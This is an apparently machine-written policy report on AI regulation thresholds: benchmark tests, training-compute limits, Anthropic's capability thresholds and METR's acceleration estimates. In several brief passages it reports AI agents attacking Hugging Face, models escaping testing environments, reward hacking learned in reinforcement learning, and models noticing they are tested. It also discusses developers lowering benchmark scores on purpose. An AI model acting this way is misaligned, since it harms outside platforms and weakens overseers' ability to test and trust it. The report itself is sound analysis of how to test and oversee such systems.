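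The three-step procedure makes it easier to get a model below the line by lowering its scores. Using GPQA-diamond alone, OpenAI would have to reduce o3-mini's score from 66% to under 2%, which would be hard to explain. But lowering its MMLU-Pro score from 79% to just under 65% would end the assessment at the first step. Regulators could guard against this by running a few randomly chosen later tests on models whose assessments end early.

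Under the study's proposed safeguards, developers could not train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and regulators would look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. Regulators would also publish exact testing instructions and perhaps ready-made software. If a regulator got a substantially better result with the methods a developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers may avoid a model with poor scores.

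Reputation is probably a deterrent for developers that sell access to their models, but less so for those that use their best models internally. A developer could also report low scores to the regulator and advertise higher ones obtained with different settings, but the advertised scores would at least give the regulator public evidence to investigate.

The instructions for the question-and-answer tests also don't specify how many tokens a model may use. DeepSeek-R1 ended up near the bottom of the table because it ran out of tokens, and a developer could get the same result deliberately by setting a low limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider underelicitation unlikely on these tests because the instructions require written-out reasoning without worked examples and specify the temperature and number of runs. The instructions would also need to include a generous token budget and the model's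 highest effort setting.

### Adding safety benchmarks

Even an accurate and honestly obtained capability score doesn't measure risk directly. In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025), one of the same researchers, argues that a model can be behind the frontier in general ability and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. GLM-5.3, which lagged behind the leading models, later showed dangerous ability in its attacks on Firefox.

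Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks. All general-purpose models would take inexpensive capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed the capability threshold, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive safety tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

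Which models the test would catch depends on whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If it had to pass the capability threshold and also fail a safety test, a very capable model that refused harmful requests could fall outside the rules until someone found a way around its refusals. Requiring only one trigger would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Vanschoren describes combining the two results, but also wants to identify harmful models whatever their general ability, which fits better with requiring only one. The Act supports that reading too, since high-impact capabilities are enough on their own and the Commission can designate other models using broader criteria, including benchmarks and evaluations.

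Safety benchmarks are also less mature. A survey cited by Vanschoren lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only narrow problems, and some rely on questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. The category includes tests of both what a model can do and what it tends to do. METR's time horizon, one example for loss of control, measures capability, while other tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer can improve refusals through training without removing the underlying ability, and users of an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

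### The Commission's use of its powers

As of late November 2026, the Commission had apparently neither changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold nor used its power to designate a model below it. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. The note "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, where a benchmark test would fit most naturally, but it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting new criteria in 2026.

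Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and reports that new models are harder to monitor.

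An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about their own models. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. Within the proposal's cost limits, one person could run all six benchmarks on a model in at most 18 working days, for about $6,000. A team of that size could check the leading models this way, though getting the best performance out of an agent may take much longer.

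## Claude models trained below the 10^26 line

Regulators depend mainly on developers for figures on training compute, and the leading developers have published few. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to models above that threshold. Legislators chose it to pick out the most advanced models, but by his account it missed some of them.

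### What Anthropic disclosed

According to the statement, most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, and many used considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that this limit includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), says McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this information would help competitors but thought the issue too important to keep secret.

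Anthropic gave no total for any model and didn't name the models below the line. "Most" suggests that at least one was above it. Anthropic also didn't explain how it counts training compute, for example whether it includes the compute used to generate training text with other models, or whether the total for a model built on an earlier one includes the earlier model's compute. The statement covers only released models. Anthropic had three stronger or comparable models in internal use between August and November, and their compute is unknown.

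Outsiders can't easily check any of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, while California's failed SB 1047 would also have placed some on the companies that supply computing power. These suppliers at least know how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

### What outsiders had estimated

According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. It was reasonable to expect the leading models of 2026 to be well over that threshold.

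Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first training of the Opus 4 models. The guess drew on the chips Anthropic probably had and on what it would cost to run a model of a given size, so it did not depend on benchmarks. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised it. The old guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, and the new one assumes 450 billion and 60. The usual formula gives:

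Old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

New guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

When the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, training compute grows with the square of a model's size. A model 31% smaller, trained on half as many tokens per parameter, needs about a quarter of the compute. Both sets of assumptions looked plausible to outsiders, but they give compute estimates on opposite sides of the 10^26 line.

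Nesov also suggests a narrow reading of the disclosure, in which several Opus models were below 10^26 FLOP, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have been above it. If that is right, the state laws still cover the strongest Claude models, and the surprise is that the models just behind them were below the line. McCandlish's wording fits this reading but also fits others, since "the frontier" could refer to Opus or Fable models.

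### The error from a benchmark trend

An estimate from benchmark scores could easily have been worse than Nesov's. Such an estimate might start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with its largest thinking budget. Anthropic has said the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate might assume 10^25. Epoch AI's trend line for record scores was at about 156 at the start of 2026, so a Claude model at the overall frontier that year would have scored at least about 156.

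The next step is to convert 17 points into compute. Ho and colleagues' fits for the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 series work out at about 11 and 6.7 points on the current index for each tenfold increase in compute. This gives:

Llama 2 slope: 17 / 11 = 1.55, and 10^1.55 = 35 times the compute

Llama 3.1 slope: 17 / 6.7 = 2.54, and 10^2.54 = 350 times the compute

The method would estimate that the new model used between 3.5 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If it was one of the models McCandlish had in mind, it actually used less than 10^26, so the method would have raised a false alarm and overestimated the compute by a factor of at least 3.5. Even with the more favorable slope, the method would avoid the false alarm only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

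The calculation fails because Anthropic changed its recipe between the two models, and the method counts every improvement as extra compute.

For OpenAI's models, inferring training compute from index scores gets even the direction of change wrong. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's internal version of it. By the Llama 2 slope, those 13 points would mean that GPT-5 had used about 15 times as much compute. OpenAI had instead put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on what was probably a smaller base model.

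### How fast training becomes more efficient

On the same day as McCandlish's statement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered an explanation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports his view that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, though it would still need huge amounts of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

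"Algorithmic progress" usually means any change that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. It includes better training data and better model designs, such as mixture-of-experts. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, can have the same effect. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much compute an older training method would need to match a newer one.

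The estimates vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 2 to 22 months. It also found that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more controlled test. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

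The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied to give a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. But the largest of these models used only 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the state thresholds. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think their test does not measure the main value of better model designs, which is to make very large training runs possible.

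*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to explain why the measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the efficiency gain appears to be a little over 3x. But if the company used the 2026 recipe with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5x. The rest of the apparent gain came from methods that work better in larger runs.

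Which figure matters depends on whether developers keep increasing compute. If they do, the first figure describes how much better the new models are than those made with the old recipe. If they stay just below 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan thinks they could, some of those extra gains will not appear. Davidson guesses that companies use the first method, and that rumors of tenfold gains each year come from it.

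The table shows how long it would take at different rates before 10^25 FLOP could do what once took 10^26.

| Rate | Gain per year | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 22 months | 1.5 times | 6 years |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 3.6 years |
| A threefold gain | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Rumored rate at companies | 10 times | 1 year |
| Halving every 2 months | 64 times | 7 months |

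The yearly review California requires would be frequent enough for the first three rates. At the last two, a threshold that was right when a legislature passed it could be ten times too high before the law took effect.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss measures pretraining more directly than benchmark scores do. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for this speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

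This could mean that algorithmic progress has sped up, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of ordinary research at once, using computing power it already had. The slow period before the break supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz also mentions that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period, which could distort the comparison. Because a company can catch up like this only once, the trend since February is weak evidence of the pace a year from now.

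The general index did not speed up as much in 2026. In a research note of December 5, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a difference that loss doesn't measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the note.

Older models show that loss and capability are only loosely connected. The table uses Kaplan's published figures, as reported by 机器之心. The two companies measured loss on different text, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

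| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. Reinforcement learning explains most of that rise, and probably some of the difference in timing between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it started using reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, Anthropic's faster pace needn't mean that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, although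 the data can't rule that out.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using loss to set limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Loss doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. It also tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it reflects efficiency gains.

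Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Because customers don't pay for low loss, developers could also make it look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how they end the training run. And a cap on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's audits of four recent models found less misaligned behavior in those with stronger base models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

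### What counts toward the total

The growth of reinforcement learning makes the rules for counting compute more important. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about six more.

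California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act is broader and covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning isn't listed but clearly fits the description.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters shows how much these choices can matter. It trains on 100 trillion tokens of text and 60 trillion tokens of its own answers. A model with 500 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion of the text tokens.

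| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Learning from its own answers | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Writing those answers | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Text from the larger model | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^26 |

A developer that counted only the steps that change the model's parameters would report 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the California threshold. But reinforcement learning requires generating answers, so the better reading of the statute seems to include that compute, which puts the model over the threshold. The EU's approach also counts the compute used to generate the larger model's text. The counting method wouldn't matter for a model far from the threshold, but "less than 10^26" could describe a model close enough that the method determines which side it falls on.

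Test-time compute isn't included in either total because it comes after training and doesn't change the parameters. The amount also depends on what users ask and how much effort they pay for, so a developer couldn't state a total before release. If the invented model writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem, it uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, so five billion such answers would add up to 10^26 FLOP.

This leaves a gap in the laws, since a model that uses more compute at test time can do things it otherwise couldn't. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that new rules were based on the assumption that capability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at test time. Adding test-time compute to the total would be a poor remedy, because heavy use would soon push a weak model over the threshold while a strong but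 rarely used model stayed under it. Testing the model at high effort would address the problem more directly.

### The case for a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is based on using compute as an initial filter, not as a measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend that regulators use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what precautions a developer must take. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, has made a similar case. A developer can calculate compute from its plans before training starts, the calculation costs almost nothing, and the developer can't lower the result by making its model perform badly in a test.

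These advantages still hold after the Claude disclosure. Anthropic evidently knows which side of the line each of its models falls on. But a first filter has to catch nearly all the models that matter, because nobody examines the ones it misses. A false alarm does less harm than a miss, since later tests can clear the model. If compute remains the filter, this is an argument for a lower threshold.

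Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish says the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. Its willingness to bring its own models under the rules makes the proposal more credible, but doesn't show how long the new threshold would remain useful. If efficiency triples each year, in about two years developers could use 10^25 FLOP to match what now takes 10^26.

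### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the 10^25 threshold on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, so it would cover much weaker ones. He also argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so rules meant for safety could protect established companies from competition.

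McCandlish's statement, four days later, weakened the first objection. The frontier models it describes are within a factor of ten of 10^25. But other companies may train less efficiently, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so Sacks's figure could be about right for the largest runs. A 10^25 line would also cover models that are no longer close to the frontier, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Kumar and Manning expect well over a hundred models to pass it by 2028.

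The second objection is stronger if the line also moves for developers below California's $500 million revenue test, who have lighter duties. Lowering it for everyone would require small firms to publish transparency reports on models that may be far behind the leaders. Lowering it only for large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare small firms this work. Sacks could still reply that a firm growing past $500 million in revenue would face a sudden cost that its largest competitors could easily afford.

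Legislators have already made concessions to such concerns. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes made to SB 53 to address opposition included raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. That exclusion now matters more than it probably seemed to at the time.

### Rules based on capability or on the developer

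Another view is that the law should base its threshold directly on capability. This would treat an efficient model and an expensive one alike if they can do the same things, and would count gains from reinforcement learning. McCandlish and Kaplan both want regulators to consider capability and how fast AI is accelerating research. 机器之心 says Kaplan proposes combining loss for early warning, a general capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research still involves people. The proposal's weakness is that a developer may already be using a model internally when most of the results arrive.

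Rules can also apply to the developer, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Kaplan's account of how computing power is used strengthens their case. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, mostly on experiments, and trains each of its models with 9 × 10^25. No single model would pass the state thresholds, but a rule based on the company's total use would cover all of them, including those it never releases. Regulators would also not have to argue over which operations belong to which model. The rule would need to be paired with a capability test, because it would miss a small company that built something dangerous with little computing power, perhaps by distilling a larger model.

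California hasn't settled which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, lists this among the early decisions that will shape it for years.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's plans

McCandlish cites a July 2026 incident as a practical failure of the 10^26 line. AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). McCandlish says that relying on the compute threshold alone left this incident outside the rules. That would be true if OpenAI had trained the models involved with less than 10^26 FLOP, because California's duty to report serious safety incidents applies to frontier models as the law defines them. Unless OpenAI discloses the models' training compute, no one else can confirm this or determine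 whether a 10^25 line would have covered the incident.

California's Government Operations Agency proposed broader changes in its November 18 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. A summary by California's governor, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

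If "all AI companies" is meant literally, a model's compute would no longer determine whether its developer has any duties, though it could still determine how demanding they are. Testing during development would also cover models like those in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI was still using internally. The recommendations would need new legislation, and if it covered every AI company, legislators would have to address Sacks's objection about small firms more fully than Anthropic does in its proposal.

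## How Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Some AI companies set their own thresholds, based on what a model could help people do. Anthropic published one of the first policies to do so, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It commits the company to testing its models for abilities that could lead to catastrophe and adding safeguards as those abilities appear. California now requires large developers to define such thresholds.

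### Two thresholds and their revisions

The policy's main thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The research threshold exists because a model that can do AI research might help produce stronger models faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic has revised both thresholds several times. The table uses Anthropic's record of these changes, a summary of the October 2024 version in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

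| Date | Weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background | Independent work on complex research tasks that usually require an expert |
| March 2025 | Adds a higher level: substantial help for moderately resourced state programs | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| September 2026 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training. CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speeding up progress |

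In 2025, "dramatically" meant making two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this means overall progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. Since July, the baseline has been the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The fastest pace in a period is at least as high as the average, so this change probably made the threshold harder to reach.

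### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Full testing takes a lot of work, so early versions of the policy based its timing on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and finds methods that get twice as much from each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. The first version of the policy required new tests after every fourfold rise.

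It also called for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, so that the tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the tests first give a warning at 10. A model at 9.9 units passes. By the next test it could have grown to just under 40 units, which would set off the warning while the model was still below 60. This works only if the tests give a warning that early. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence.

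The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but applied it to results on automated tests in the risky fields. A model needed a full assessment if it did as well on these tests as a model with four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered a full assessment. The effective-compute comparison resembles the "Llama 2 equivalent" that Ruan and colleagues calculated, because both express a score as the compute an older recipe would need to reach it. A more efficient recipe would make this a poor estimate of actual compute, but the company wants to count such efficiency gains.

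When Anthropic starts an assessment now depends more on releases and the calendar. Under the process described in the September 2026 card, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, and publishes a system card with each release and regular risk reports covering all its models. It may skip the most labor-intensive studies for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, which serves the same purpose as the old trigger but without a fixed multiple. Effective compute is still useful for explaining the AI research threshold because it combines the two main sources of progress.

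### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 together. It kept Sonnet 4 under its existing safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but put Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. The ASL-3 safeguards make it harder to misuse a model for catastrophic harm and harder to steal its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had already prepared them because it expected that one of its next models might need them.

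The tests for biological weapons included virology questions, longer tasks with software tools, and probing by biodefense experts. The most direct was a controlled trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The system card for the two models gives these average scores:

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
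|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 5 would mean a significant additional risk of catastrophe, and that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was slightly below 2.8. If the Opus group's true average were at the bottom of its range and the internet group's at the top, the factor would be 50 / 38, or 1.3. At the opposite extremes, it would be 76 / 12, or 6.3. Both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once, but a somewhat smaller error could still put Opus 4 above 2.8.

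Sonnet 4 could have reached a factor of 4.4 by the same crude method, so the trial alone can't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Sonnet 4's lower central estimate and the other tests must have mattered too.

Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported at the time. The company had not found that the model had done so. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a model to stay under the ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

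### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold if they show that it lacks some ability it would need to be dangerous. Concluding that it has crossed the threshold requires showing that it has every ability it would need. An easy benchmark can reveal a missing ability but usually can't establish that the model has all of them. A model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide someone through making a virus, but one that answers them all may still fail at planning, troubleshooting or laboratory work.

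Suppose that 99% of dangerous models would pass an easy test, and so would 60% of harmless ones. An evaluator who initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that estimate to less than 1% if the model fails, but raise it only to 29% if the model passes. Once nearly every new model passes, evaluators learn little from the test.

This has already happened to several of Anthropic's biology tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 80% notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 58%, compared with 22% for human experts. Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model may have crossed CB-1. It has treated recent models as if they had crossed it and applied the required safeguards.

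CB-2 is much harder to judge because no short test can show that a model replaces a world-leading specialist. Two of Anthropic's automated tests for it measure skill at designing or assessing biological sequences, which the company calls "necessary but insufficient" for the danger it has in mind. Mythos 5.1 did as well as the top American job candidates on one of these tests. In a planning exercise on a crop disease, five teams of biologists worked with experts in using AI. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise that the microbiologists lacked.

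Anthropic nevertheless ruled CB-2 out, mainly on the judgment of experts who had worked with the model. None of them rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading expert. They found that it rarely had new ideas, agreed too readily with weak plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. But their ratings varied widely. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a zero. Anthropic also restricted the model's use in advanced biology more than it had for weaker models, so its safeguards again went further than its finding required.

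### Looking for a bend in the index

For AI research, Anthropic has largely stopped using fixed tasks to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Recent models beat the best human results on many of its automated tests, and it did not run those tests for Mythos 5.1. The company had already written in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It now relies on its staff, who use each new model in their own work and judge whether it could replace them, and on its analysts, who check whether progress has sped up.

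Anthropic checks progress using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A guide to the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how the company looked for a bend in the trend when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic split the timeline at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace held steady, and 2 means it doubled.

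The result can be sensitive to the scores near the split. Suppose the best model scored 130 two years ago, 144 one year ago and 165 today. The index rose by 14 points in the first year and 21 in the second, a ratio of 1.5. If the middle score were measured 3 points too low, the rises would appear to be 11 and 24, and the ratio would be 2.2, enough to cross a threshold of 2. Using more models reduces the effect of one bad score, but it doesn't remove an error that affects all the older models.

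An error of 3 points in a score is realistic. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on Anthropic's index in September, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. In December, Kaplan published a score of 169.9 for Fable 5, an earlier model, so Anthropic had probably changed the data or the scale in between. A slope is meaningful only if all the scores come from the same version of the index.

In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was above the older trend but roughly on the line that models had followed since Mythos Preview. It saw no further acceleration, and no sustained doubling of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. For these reasons, and because it judged the model "not close" to replacing senior researchers, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. However, the company was less confident than before, and had noted early signs of a possible acceleration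 in its August risk report.

The first outside readings of the trend differed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats the jump to Mythos Preview as a possible start of faster progress. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outsiders' estimates put the same model on the existing trend of the public index. The public index and Anthropic's version use different benchmarks, and many of Anthropic's are internal, so outsiders can't easily find out why the results differ.

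### METR's estimate of the slope

METR examined Anthropic more closely in the autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen interviews and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

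| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It offers two possible explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the bend, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warned about the earlier bend, in 2024, that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

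*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Whether this meets the threshold depends on the meaning of "AI-attributable". If AI must double the pace by itself, the central estimate falls short, because 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a pace of 1 + 0.72, or 1.72 times. If the total pace must double and AI is a plausible cause, the estimate of 1.9 is just short. On either reading, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to rule the threshold out.

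The baseline can matter even more. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, about when Epoch AI's public index sped up from 8 to 15 points a year. If Anthropic's index sped up similarly, its recent pace would be about 3.6 times its pace before 2024 (1.9 × 15 / 8).

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from the public version that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

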